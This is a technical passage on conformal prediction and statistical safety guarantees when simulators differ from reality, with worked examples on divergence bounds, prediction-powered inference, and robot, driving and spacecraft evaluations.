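Total variation is the easiest to interpret, because it equals the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. Suppose 1% of simulated roads and 4% of real roads are icy, and everything else keeps its relative frequency. Then r is 4 on ice and about 0.97 elsewhere, and the total variation distance is

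½ × (0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.0303) = 0.03.

To find the right d, suppose that a share β of simulated runs have scores of at most d. The real share z may be smaller. If we record only whether each score is above d, the divergence between reality and the simulator is

β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)).

Discarding the other details of a run can't increase the divergence, so this divergence must be at most τ. The worst-case coverage, g(β), is the smallest z that satisfies this condition. Cauchois and colleagues prove that a standard quantile of the simulated scores, taken at a higher level than usual, covers the worst case. With n calibration runs, the engineer takes the k-th smallest score, where k is the smallest whole number for which g(k/(n+1)) is at least 1 − ε.

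For total variation, the expression above equals |β − z|, so the worst-case coverage is simply β − τ. With ε = 0.05, τ = 0.03 and n = 1,000, the engineer needs

k ≥ 1,001 × (1 − 0.05 + 0.03) = 980.98,

so k is 981. Without the allowance for a shift it would be 951. The half-width d is now the 20th-largest calibration error instead of the 50th-largest. Hashemi and colleagues express the same correction as an adjusted miscoverage level:

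1 − (1 + 1/n)(1 − ε + τ) = 1 − 1.001 × 0.98 ≈ 0.019.

To cover at least 95% of the real scores when the shift τ is 0.03, the engineer sets the bound to cover about 98.1% of the simulated ones. If τ is actually 0.04, coverage is still at least 94%, so a small underestimate of τ weakens the guarantee only a little.

The general proof by Cauchois and colleagues assumes that f(r) eventually grows faster than any multiple of r, which excludes total variation. But total variation directly limits how much more often a score can exceed d in reality than in simulation, so that case can be handled without their proof.

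### When no finite bound exists

Suppose τ = 0.05, and reality follows the simulator 95% of the time but otherwise produces an error of a kilometre. The total variation distance between the two is at most 0.05, and would still be if the error were a thousand kilometres. Any d below the size of that error misses at least 5% of real runs. If ε = 0.05, that is already the full miss rate allowed, so the simulator would have to never produce a score above d, which no finite number of runs can establish. If τ is larger than ε, even unlimited simulation does not help.

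The number of calibration runs needed for a finite d rises steeply as τ approaches ε, as the table shows for ε = 0.05. The last column gives the number needed for calibration-conditional coverage with δ = 0.05.

| τ (total variation) | Minimum n, on average | Minimum n, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 74 |
| 0.03 | 49 | 149 |
| 0.04 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.049 | 999 | 2,995 |
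| 0.05 | none | none |

The Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences have no such cut-off. Both are infinite if an outcome that the simulator never produces has positive probability in reality, so a finite τ assumes that neither the kilometre error nor conditions missing from the simulator, such as friction of 0.1, can occur. Total variation allows such conditions as long as their total probability is at most τ, but it does not limit what happens under them.

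### From trajectories to scores

The correction needs a limit on the shift in scores, but an engineer may find it natural to limit the shift in whole trajectories. A limit on trajectories also limits the scores, because the score is a fixed function of the trajectory. For example, if the total variation distance between the real and simulated trajectory distributions is at most τ, then the real and simulated probabilities that the score is above d differ by at most τ, since whether the score is above d depends only on the trajectory.

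For the other divergences, we use the fact that the ratio r for a score is the average of the ratios for the trajectories with that score, weighted by how often the simulator produces them. Because f is convex, f of an average is at most the average of f. Merging trajectories into scores therefore cannot increase the divergence, a result known as the data processing inequality.

Comparing the distributions of the surrogate's errors, rather than of the data, can greatly reduce the distance between simulator and reality. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that the distance between distributions of high-dimensional data may be extremely large even when the prediction errors have similar distributions. A deterministic simulator is an extreme case. If the real car always stops a millimetre later than the simulated one, no real pair of θ and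 robustness occurs in the simulator, so the total variation distance between the pairs is 1, its maximum. But the surrogate's errors shift by only a millimetre, so if they are spread evenly over a metre or more, the distance between their distributions is at most about 0.001.

Measuring τ on the scores is therefore much better, but the guarantee then covers only the surrogate's errors. The bound on the overall failure probability also includes the doubtful share, which is the share of conditions in which the surrogate can't rule out a failure. If real roads are icier than simulated ones, the doubtful share grows too, and the engineer has to recalculate it with real frequencies. If τ instead limits the total variation distance between simulated and real runs, including their conditions, it covers both terms. In the earlier example, the braking car's failure probability was at most 0.63% in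 the simulator, so a shift of τ = 0.01 would raise the bound to 1.63%.

### What a small shift does to a rare failure

In that example, the shift contributes more to the bound than everything else combined. The problem is worse for a very safe car. Suppose the simulated failure probability p is known to be exactly 0.0001, so that there is no sampling error, and let q be the real failure probability. If we record only whether a run fails, a divergence of at most τ requires

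p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ τ.

The largest q that satisfies this is the worst real failure rate. A real distribution can always reach it by making every failing run more frequent by the same factor and every successful run less frequent.

For total variation, both terms equal ½(q − p), so the worst rate is p + τ. With τ = 0.01, the worst rate is 0.0101, about 100 times the simulated rate of 0.0001.

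**Kullback–Leibler divergence.** The condition becomes

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ τ.

This has no closed-form solution, but a computer can find q by bisection. For τ = 0.01, the worst rate is about 0.0038. At that value, the first term is about 0.0137 and the second is about −0.0037.

**Chi-squared divergence.** The two terms are (q − p)²/p and (q − p)²/(1 − p), which add up to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). The worst rate is therefore

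p + √(τp(1 − p)).

For τ = 0.1, this is about 0.0033. Some authors define this divergence with an extra factor of ½, which replaces τ with 2τ under the root. Cauchois and colleagues pair the 2τ version with the function (r − 1)², but the correct function for it is ½(r − 1)².

The engineer can instead assume that the density ratio r never exceeds some number Λ, rather than limiting an average. The real probability of any set of runs is then at most Λ times its simulated probability, so for a simulated failure rate p, the worst real failure rate is Λp.

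The radii of these four distances are not comparable. For example, a total variation of 0.01 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 are different assumptions, and neither converts exactly into the other. The last two columns of the table therefore compare all four distances on the same shift, the increase in icy roads from 1% to 4%.

| Distance | Example radius | Worst real rate | Radius of the ice shift | Worst real rate |
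|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.03 | 0.0301 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.01 | 0.0038 | 0.026 | 0.0077 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.091 | 0.0031 |
| Density ratio | Λ = 10 | 0.0010 | Λ = 4 | 0.0004 |

If the car fails in 1% of icy runs and never in other runs, the real failure rate after this shift is 0.0004. The density ratio gives this figure, while total variation gives a figure 75 times as high. The total variation distance measures how much probability moved, here 3%, but not where it went, so the bound has to cover the worst case, in which all of it moved to failures.

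The cap on the density ratio r gives the best bound because it is the strongest assumption. It has to hold for every kind of run, including very rare ones for which the engineer has almost no data. No finite cap holds if the simulator omits conditions that occur in reality. The same is true if r compares whole runs and a deterministic simulator gets their results wrong.

The distances also differ in how much the worst rate falls when an engineer makes the car safer in simulation. Suppose a redesign reduces p from 0.0001 to 0.000001, while the radius stays at the example value in the table. The worst rate falls by a factor of 100 for the density ratio, about 10 for chi-squared and less than 2.5 for Kullback–Leibler. For total variation, it stays at about 0.01.

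A useful guarantee about rare failures requires the shift between the simulated and real distributions to be tiny. If the simulated failure rate is 0.0001, guaranteeing a real rate of at most 0.0002 requires a total variation or chi-squared divergence of at most 0.0001, or a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most about 0.00004.

### Experiments with deliberate shifts

In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues tested the total variation correction on trajectory tubes. They created a "real" system by increasing the random noise in the simulated one, so the same starting state led to a different distribution of trajectories. Weighting by starting state couldn't correct this error.

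They fixed the limit τ beforehand and chose noise levels that brought the shift between the two score distributions close to it. They checked the shift by estimating it from 300,000 trajectories. Each test used 10,000 calibration runs from the original simulator.

| System | Noise variance multiplied by | τ allowed | Estimated shift | Guaranteed coverage | Coverage with correction | Coverage without |
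|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 80% | 88.58% | 70.86% |
| Quadcopter | 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 70% | 80.50% | 49.64% |
| Oscillator | 1.9 | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 77% | 95.87% | 55.73% |

The coverage columns give the share of scores within the bound. In all three tests, the ordinary method fell well short of the guarantee and the corrected method exceeded it. The correction was somewhat cautious. Both quadcopter tests used a bound with 95% coverage in the original simulator. The shifts reduced this coverage by 6.4 and 14.5 percentage points, but shifts of those sizes could have reduced it by about 14 and 24 points in the worst case.

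The uncorrected oscillator shows that a shift can also reduce coverage by nearly the maximum possible for its size. Coverage fell from a nominal 77% to 55.7%, a loss of 21.3 points. This slightly exceeds the estimated shift of 20.9 points, but the difference is within the chance variation of the calibration set.

The tubes were a weaker test for the quadcopter because they are wider than any single run requires. All 10,000 test runs stayed inside the quadcopter's tube in both experiments, even without the correction. For the oscillator, 95.9% of runs stayed inside the corrected tube and 56.5% stayed inside the uncorrected one.

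In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) applied the correction to monitors that forecast the rest of a run. In one example, they added random noise to the altitude of a single simulated F-16 flight at every time step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. A neural network forecast the last five steps, and they wanted a lower bound on robustness that would hold in 80% of runs.

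They estimated τ = 0.142 by fitting smooth curves to the scores of 1,000 trajectories from each distribution and measuring the total variation distance between the curves. They ran 50 repetitions, each with 2,000 calibration and 100 test trajectories. The direct variant, which calibrates the robustness forecast itself, reached 80% coverage only with the correction. The indirect variants, which build the bound from separate forecasts of each part of the specification, reached 80% coverage even without the correction because their bounds were more conservative.

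The correction is another reason to use one maximum score for all time steps. When the engineer divides ε among H steps, as in the original indirect method, the bound is finite only if τ is below ε/H. With ε = 0.2 and five steps, that limit is 0.04, but τ is 0.142 in this example. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the maximum score, which only requires τ to be below 0.2.

Their second example is a simulated robot arm that shows a box to a human inspector and then puts it down. In the calibration data, both coordinates of the box's starting position are spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.60 metres. In the test data, both ranges move up by one centimetre. The two squares of possible positions share 90.25% (0.95²) of their area, so the total variation distance between the starting positions is 0.0975. The estimated shift in the scores was smaller, as the data processing inequality allows, at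 0.051 for the direct variant and 0.076 for the indirect ones. The indirect variants' coverage exceeded the 80% target.

Almost 10% of the test starting positions never occur in the calibration data. Importance weights could not have corrected for these missing conditions, and the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences between the test and calibration starting positions are infinite. The total variation correction can still work, because the missing positions are only a centimetre outside the calibration range and the arm's forecasts there are probably about as accurate as elsewhere.

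In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, a follow-up on drone swarms, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reduced the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9. The estimated τ was 0.172 for a monitor that checks whether one drone in a swarm of five avoids obstacles and reaches its goal. With a target of 80% and 500 calibration runs, the corrected bound uses the 14th-largest score instead of the 100th-largest. With this correction, coverage over 50 repetitions was centred above 80%.

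A second specification also required that drone to stay in contact with an observer on the ground, through other drones if necessary. Under this specification, τ was 0.140 for five drones, 0.077 for seven and 0.145 for ten. With five drones, the uncorrected direct method missed the target.

A change in speed of less than 2% therefore used up 17 of the 20 percentage points that the target allowed for errors. At ε = 0.05, there would have been no finite bound. All these experiments had coverage targets between 70% and 80%, which leave room for shifts of this size but are far too low for a safety requirement.

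The "real" data in all three studies also came from simulators. Zhao and colleagues calculated τ from samples of the shifted distribution, which an engineer would not have before deployment. They say that τ is often a tuning parameter in practice. The experiments show that the correction works when τ is large enough, but they do not test whether an engineer could choose a suitable τ in advance.

### Calibration runs from different sources

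Robust conformal inference assumes that all calibration runs come from one distribution. An engineer may instead have runs from several versions of a simulator, or runs that depend on one another. Barber and colleagues bound the loss of coverage in such cases without assuming anything about the joint distribution of the runs.

In their method, the engineer gives each calibration run a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The run's score receives probability wᵢ/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ), the remaining probability goes to infinity, and d is the 1 − ε quantile of this distribution. Equal weights of 1 give the ordinary method. Now imagine swapping calibration run i with the new run, and let tᵢ be the total variation distance between the original list of runs and the list after the swap. Coverage is at least 1 − ε minus

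(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

If the runs are exchangeable, swapping run i with the new run doesn't change their joint distribution, so every tᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds for any weights. If the runs are independent and the distributions of run i and the new run are a distance τᵢ apart, then tᵢ is at most 2τᵢ − τᵢ². The factor of 2 appears because the swap changes the distribution at two positions.

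For 1,000 calibration runs from one simulator with τ = 0.03, this bounds the ordinary method's loss at 5.9 percentage points. The direct argument for total variation bounds it at 3 points, so the direct argument is tighter when all the runs share a distribution.

Barber and colleagues' result is more useful when some runs are more realistic than others. Suppose an engineer has 900 runs from an old tyre model at a distance of 0.10 from reality, and 100 from a corrected model at a distance of 0.01. With equal weights, the loss could be up to 17.3 points. Reducing each old run's weight to 0.01 lowers that limit to 3.4 points, and leaving the old runs out lowers it to 2.0. But with only the 100 new runs, a finite interval requires ε to be at least 1/101, and d varies more from one calibration set to another.

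The distances can again be defined on the scores alone, which usually makes them much smaller. Unlike importance weights, the weights in this method must not depend on the data, but they can also limit the damage when the simulator gives wrong results or omits some conditions. If there is no shift, they leave the coverage guarantee intact, whereas badly estimated importance weights could invalidate it.

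## Can real-world tests measure or correct the simulator's error?

The corrections for distribution shift take τ, the size of the shift, as given. The resulting bound is no more reliable than the evidence for τ, which has to come from the real system.

### Estimating the size of the shift

Zhao and colleagues estimated τ for their drone swarms from the nonconformity scores of 800 trajectories from the original simulator and 500 from the altered one. For each group, they placed a small bell curve on each score and added up the curves to get a smooth density. They computed the total variation distance between the two densities, repeated this for each kind of score, and kept the largest distance. The test trajectories came from the same 500, so the estimate of τ was made partly from the test data. In a similar example, Lindemann and colleagues obtained 0.129 and used it directly as the limit.

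Such an estimate of τ can be too low because smoothing blurs real differences, or too high because of chance differences between the samples. Suppose the simulator matches reality perfectly, and an engineer compares 50 simulated scores with 50 real ones, using histograms with 20 equally likely bins. The estimated τ will average about 0.34, although the true value is zero. With 500 scores from each, it will average about 0.11, and with the 300,000 trajectories that Hashemi and colleagues could simulate, it will be below 0.005.

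Samples of this size are too small for comparing whole trajectories. Even if we record only whether each of the 1,200 numbers in a quadcopter trajectory is high or low, there are 2^1200 possible patterns. Two samples may have no pattern in common, in which case the estimated distance would be 1 even if the distributions were identical. Reducing each run to one score avoids this problem, but the resulting τ applies only to that score, so a specification that uses a different score requires a new estimate of τ.

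Importance weights are hard to estimate for similar reasons. One common method trains a classifier to distinguish real conditions from simulated ones. The weight at θ is the classifier's odds that θ is real, multiplied by the ratio of simulated to real sample sizes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 simulated roads and 4 of 200 real ones are icy. The odds that an icy road is real are 4 to 10, so the weight is 0.4 × 50 = 20. But 4 icy roads out of 200 are compatible with a true share from about 0.5% to 5%, so the correct weight could be from about 5 to 50. If the classifier is given whole trajectories, it may separate the two groups perfectly by a trivial difference in sensor noise, which would give every simulated run a weight of zero.

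### What a small real sample can't show

Suppose reality follows the simulator except that, with probability τ on each run, something happens that the simulator leaves out. This event occurs in none of n real runs with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ, in which case the runs look exactly like simulated ones. By the rule of three, no analysis of n real runs can establish, with 95% confidence, an upper bound on τ smaller than about 3/n. With 100 real runs, that limit is about 3%.

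This is far too large for rare failures. To guarantee that a simulated failure rate of 0.0001 at most doubles in reality, τ must be at most 0.0001, and confirming that would take about 30,000 real runs. If none of those runs failed, they would show that p is at most 0.0001 without using the simulator.

For a moderate ε, an engineer can skip τ and calibrate on the real system. Taking the largest of 59 real errors as the half-width d gives 95% coverage with 95% confidence. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) combines a small real calibration set with a much larger synthetic one, and aims for coverage that holds whatever the two distributions are. If the synthetic data resemble the real data, they can reduce some of the imprecision that comes from a small real set. But a guarantee that also holds when the two are unrelated must rest on the real runs, so an engineer still needs the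 usual minimum number of real calibration runs.

### Correcting an average

An engineer who only wants the average real result doesn't need to know the whole shift. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the simulator's average error and subtracts it. It works as follows:

1. Draw n + N conditions from the real operating distribution and recreate each one in the simulator.
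2. Choose n of them at random and test the real system under those conditions too.
3. Average the N results that have no real counterpart.
4. For each of the n paired tests, subtract the simulated result from the real one, and average these differences.
5. Add the two averages.

Let Yᵢ and fᵢ be the real and simulated results of paired test i, and let f̃ⱼ be the result of simulation j among the other N. The estimate is

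(f̃₁ + … + f̃_N)/N + ((Y₁ − f₁) + … + (Yₙ − fₙ))/n.

The first part equals the simulator's mean result on average, and the second equals the real mean minus the simulator's mean. Their sum is therefore right on average even if the simulator is poor. With large samples, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(s_d²/n + s_f²/N),

where s_d² is the variance of the differences and s_f² is the variance of the simulated results.

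Suppose an engineer tests the braking car on an icy track, where failures are common. In 10,000 simulations, 15% of runs fail. The engineer also makes 100 paired tests:

| | Real car fails | Real car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car fails | 14 | 2 |
| Simulated car passes | 6 | 78 |

The real car fails 20 of the 100 real tests and the simulated car fails 16, so the correction is 4 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 15% to 19%. The differences have a variance of 0.078, so the correction has a standard error of 2.8 points. The 10,000 simulations add very little to that error, and the interval runs from about 13.5% to 24.5%. The real tests alone would give an interval of 12.2% to 27.8%, and it would take about 200 of them to match the narrower interval.

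The method helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. If the two have equal variances, their correlation must be above one half. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every simulated result by a number λ. The estimate stays right on average for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ keeps the variance no larger than with real tests alone. In the braking example, the best λ is about 0.8, and the estimate becomes 19.2%. With unlimited simulation, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation.

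### Sixty tests of a robot arm

The ±1.96 formula relies on a normal approximation, which can fail when n is small. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method whose interval is valid for any number of tests. It uses an algorithm by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas that checks every candidate value m for the mean through imaginary bets. A gambler starts with one coin and bets that the results will tend to be above m, or below it. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ coins is at most δ. The algorithm discards every m for which the money reaches that amount, and the remaining values form the interval. Besides the results themselves, the algorithm requires only their smallest and largest possible values.

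The researchers tested two controllers on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. One, a diffusion policy, had learned to put a tomato on a plate. The other, π₀, is a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. For each real starting position, they averaged the simulated scores from 20 slightly different positions to make the simulated results more stable.

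Each analysis used 60 paired tests and 90% intervals, with up to 700 additional simulated objects for the diffusion policy and about 2,100 for π₀. Each paired test of the diffusion policy averaged results over five positions of the object, so the 60 tests required 300 real attempts.

| Controller | Mean real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real tests saved |
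|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, simulation reduced the average interval width from 0.187 to 0.16. Width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so matching this reduction with real tests alone would take about 82 objects instead of 60. The variances suggest that simulation could save nearly half of the real tests. The guaranteed interval saves fewer, partly because its calculation allows for differences between real and simulated scores from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as that of the scores.

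More simulation soon stopped helping because the 60 paired tests limited the precision of the correction. In the last row, π₀ nearly always succeeded, and the simulator's occasional failures did not match the real ones. The differences between simulated and real scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so using simulation made the estimate worse.

The guarantee also assumes that the additional objects come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Badithela and colleagues took them from an existing library of 3D models and filtered out those unlike the real objects. With four positions, the simulated π₀ scored 0.82 on the tested objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. If the additional objects are harder, the corrected estimate of about 0.78 is too low for the tested objects, where the real average was 0.83.

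### Larger savings in driving

*Sim2Val* (2025) applies a closely related method, control variates, to driving. A simulator reconstructs recorded road scenes, so each real drive has a simulated twin. The real and simulated values of the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections had a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 more simulations to the 138 paired drives cut the variance by 82.9%, giving an interval as narrow as 807 real drives alone would give. The number of simulations was the main limit, because even a perfect simulator could only have matched 138 + 781 = 919 real drives.

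Badithela and colleagues object that this method's interval isn't guaranteed to be valid for small samples. The method uses an estimated variance in Chebyshev's inequality, which requires an upper bound on the true variance, and the estimate can be too low. They compared the methods on two simulators with different lighting, where they could check coverage against 400 further runs. The coverage of the control-variate intervals sometimes fell as the number of simulations grew.

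The predictions can also come from a surrogate model. *X4Val* (2026) describes a case study in which Germany represents a new country where a driving system has had little testing. The surrogate uses features from a front-camera image and the car's velocity and acceleration to predict the error in the car's planned position three seconds ahead.

### A second robot evaluation

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used prediction-powered inference for a task in which a robot arm grasps an E-shaped object. They scanned the real workspace to build the simulation. For each of two controllers, they ran 1,000 simulations and three separate sets of 20 paired tests, and compared the results with the success rate in 300 real attempts.

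| Controller | Real tests only | After correction | 300 real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π₀ | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The correction reduced the standard deviation between sets from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π₀.₅, and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π₀. The largest error fell from 10 points to 6 for π₀.₅ and from 5.3 to 3.3 for π₀.

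Much of this improvement was probably luck. The real and simulated robots disagreed in 19 of the 60 paired tests of π₀.₅, with only the real one succeeding in 12 and only the simulated one in 7. Because they disagreed so often, a correction based on 20 tests has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the real success rate in the same tests. Corrected estimates should therefore vary slightly more than uncorrected ones, and three sets are too few to measure the variation reliably. The correlation between real and simulated outcomes was about 0.32, so even the best λ would remove only about a tenth of the variance. For π₀, with 15 disagreements, the two standard errors are nearly equal.

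### Rare failures again

When failures are rare, the paired tests may contain no disagreements at all. A real failure must occur either in a condition where the simulated system also fails or in one where it passes, so

p ≤ (simulated failure rate) + P(the real system fails and the simulated one passes).

If n paired tests show no disagreement, the last term can still be as large as about 3/n. With 300 paired tests and a simulated failure rate of 0.0001, the bound on p is about 1%. Reducing the last term to 0.0001 takes about 30,000 paired tests, the same number needed to certify the real system without a simulator.

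The normal approximation does not capture this uncertainty. Suppose the real car fails in 0.1% of runs that the simulated car passes. In 500 paired tests, there is a 61% chance of seeing no disagreement. If none appears, the formula gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty, and with enough simulations the interval excludes the true failure rate. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method that uses predictions to help decide which cases to label. On a dataset with rare events, the method's intervals contained the true value far less often than intended.

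Estimating a rare failure rate precisely takes even more tests than bounding it. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) calculates that an estimate within 10% of the true rate, with 95% confidence, requires about 400/p plain runs. For p = 0.0001, that is 4 million real tests. A correlation of 0.995 between real and simulated outcomes would reduce this to about 40,000. But if the real and simulated systems fail at the same rate, such a correlation means that the simulator reproduces about 199 of every 200 real failures. An engineer would need to observe many real failures before having any reason to believe this.

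### Bounding the gap at every state

A different approach tries to bound the simulator's error everywhere, including in untested conditions. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model of a system with a detailed simulator that includes random noise and stands in for reality. Each takes a state x and a control input u and gives the state one time step later. A simulation-gap function γ(x, u) bounds the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state for every x and u.

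To find γ, the researchers choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a distance h of one of them. They run the simulator many times from each sample state with each input and average the results. They then fit a function g(x, u) that lies above all the measured gaps, with a margin for the noise in the averages. Finally, they extend the limit to the states between the samples:

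γ(x, u) = g(x, u) + L·h + a second margin for noise.

L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Here it is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the model, the simulator's average and g.

Suppose a model's stopping distance is wrong by 0.10 metres at a friction of 0.50, and this error changes by at most 2 metres per unit of friction. At a friction of 0.51, the error is then at most 0.12 metres. This bound holds as long as the limit of 2 applies over the whole range. Suppose instead that the engineer has sampled at 0.50 and 0.52, and a software fault adds 3 metres at 0.51 but nothing at the sample points. The error then changes at 300 metres per unit of friction, and the engineer can't detect this from the samples.

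Sangeerth and colleagues say their assumption isn't restrictive because L can be estimated from data. An earlier version of the method, *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025), uses a neural network for g and also relies on estimated constants. But an estimate from samples reflects only the changes in those samples, so a guarantee needs a limit from another source, such as the physics of the system or an inspection of its software. The 2026 method also needs a limit on the variance of the simulator's noise, which the researchers estimated from data too.

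One experiment tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed with an older gap function that ignores noise collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting position. A controller designed with the new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Those 1,000 runs alone show, with 95% confidence, that its collision probability from that position is at most 0.3%. In a second experiment, the new method kept a pendulum's average path within its limits, while a controller based on the older gap function did not.

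The reported guarantee of 95.95% for the TurtleBot is harder to accept. Putting the published variance limits into the paper's formula gives about 57%. The proof also limits the sampling error at only one state and input at a time, whereas g requires the estimates to be accurate at all states and inputs at once. The stated spacing of h = 0.017 would require at least 4.9 million sample states. With 441 inputs and 1,000 repetitions each, that is over two trillion simulated steps, far more than could be run in the reported 8.7 hours. The bound is also very loose, because it allows a position error of 0.112 per time step, while the robot can travel at most 0.01.

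Even a correct proof would cover only the average next state. If half of the runs pass an obstacle too far left and half too far right, the average path can look perfect even though every run is bad. Sangeerth and colleagues leave both hardware measurements and guarantees for the actual trajectory to future work.

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) describes a method that includes hardware. It represents the gap between simulator and hardware by a single number, adds disturbances of that size to the simulator, and records the lowest safety value in n runs. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the probability that a further run of this uncertain simulator falls below that value is at most ε. The bound uses the same arithmetic as counting failures and needs no Lipschitz constant. The hardware demonstrations, on the Robotarium robot test bed and a four-legged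 robot, all succeeded.

### From rendered to real spacecraft

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) measures what happens when engineers calibrate on synthetic images and ignore the gap between those and real ones. The task is for a satellite to determine another spacecraft's position and orientation from a camera image. Synthetic images come with exact labels, but labelled images from orbit are almost impossible to obtain.

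A neural network, trained only on synthetic images, locates 11 points on the spacecraft and gives a confidence for each. The nonconformity score of an image is the largest product of confidence and pixel error among these points. Calibration uses these scores to set a disk around each predicted point, larger where the network is less confident. The prediction is the set of all positions and orientations that put every point inside its disk. If there are none, the set is empty, and the operator can tell that something is wrong.

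The real images show a physical model of the spacecraft in a laboratory, with 6,740 taken in soft light and 2,791 under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight. The researchers used CycleGAN, a neural network that changes the style of an image, to correct for the gap between synthetic and real images. It gave the synthetic calibration images the lighting and textures of the real ones without changing the geometry, so the original labels still applied. The table shows the percentage of real images for which the predicted set contained the spacecraft's true position and orientation.

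| ε | Target | Soft light, synthetic | Soft light, restyled | Sunlight, synthetic | Sunlight, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80.4% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 92.9% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 31.2% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 10.4% | 92.1% | 1.5% | 87.9% |

With synthetic calibration, coverage collapsed at every level except ε = 0.05. In many of the misses, the predicted set was not empty but excluded the truth. These silent failures affected up to 43.5% of images with synthetic calibration and at most 3.3% with restyled images. A second restyling network, DUNIT, gave almost the same results.

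The table also shows how large a real shift can be. At ε = 0.2, about 80% of synthetic scores but only 10.6% of scores in sunlight fell below the threshold, so the total variation distance is at least about 0.69. With a shift this large, the worst-case correction gives no finite bound for any ε up to 0.69. Yet the uncorrected method happened to reach its target at ε = 0.05. The total variation distance measures the largest shift anywhere in the distribution, which may be far from the threshold the engineer needs.

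After restyling, coverage hardly changed as ε rose, so the method did not reproduce the distribution of real scores. It produced bounds large enough for most real images, but these bounds were less precise. In two example images at ε = 0.1, the median disk radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. Coverage still fell slightly short at ε = 0.05.

The correction needed no labelled real images, but it needed thousands of unlabelled ones to train CycleGAN. The researchers later tested on these same images, which favoured the method. A mission couldn't do the same with images it has not yet taken. Chenni and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee, because measuring the remaining difference in scores would require labelled real images.

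### Assumptions and real tests

All of these methods except the gap function need real tests or images that represent the conditions of use. The table lists what else they assume and how much real data they need.

| Method | Further assumption | Real data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on real runs | None | 59 runs for ε = δ = 0.05 |
| Estimate τ, then correct for it | The estimate is not below the true shift | At least about 3/τ runs to confirm τ with 95% confidence |
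| Estimate importance weights | The simulator gives the right results and covers every real condition | Enough recorded conditions to include each rare kind many times, but no measured outcomes |
| Prediction-powered inference | The simulator can recreate each real condition | Tens of paired tests for common failures, about 3/p to bound a rare one at p |
| Simulation-gap function | Valid limits on rates of change and on noise | Samples throughout the state space, rising exponentially with the number of state variables |
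| Restyled images | Restyling preserves geometry, and the network makes similar errors on restyled and real images | Thousands of unlabelled images in the study, and labelled ones to verify coverage |

The real data also have to stay representative after the tests end. If the brakes wear or the first snow falls, the engineer has to recalibrate during operation.

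## What happens when the shift changes over time or is caused by the system itself?

A bound that holds at release can stop holding because the surroundings change, as when snow falls or traffic gets denser. The system can also cause the change itself. Suppose an engineer calibrates the braking car in traffic, finds that it predicts other drivers less accurately than hoped, and makes it brake earlier. Other drivers now see a longer gap in front of the car and more of them pull into it, so they no longer behave like the drivers in the calibration runs.

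Robust conformal inference works in both cases as long as the shift stays below τ, but a τ fixed at release must be large enough for the worst shift the car will ever encounter. Another option is to keep adjusting the intervals during operation.

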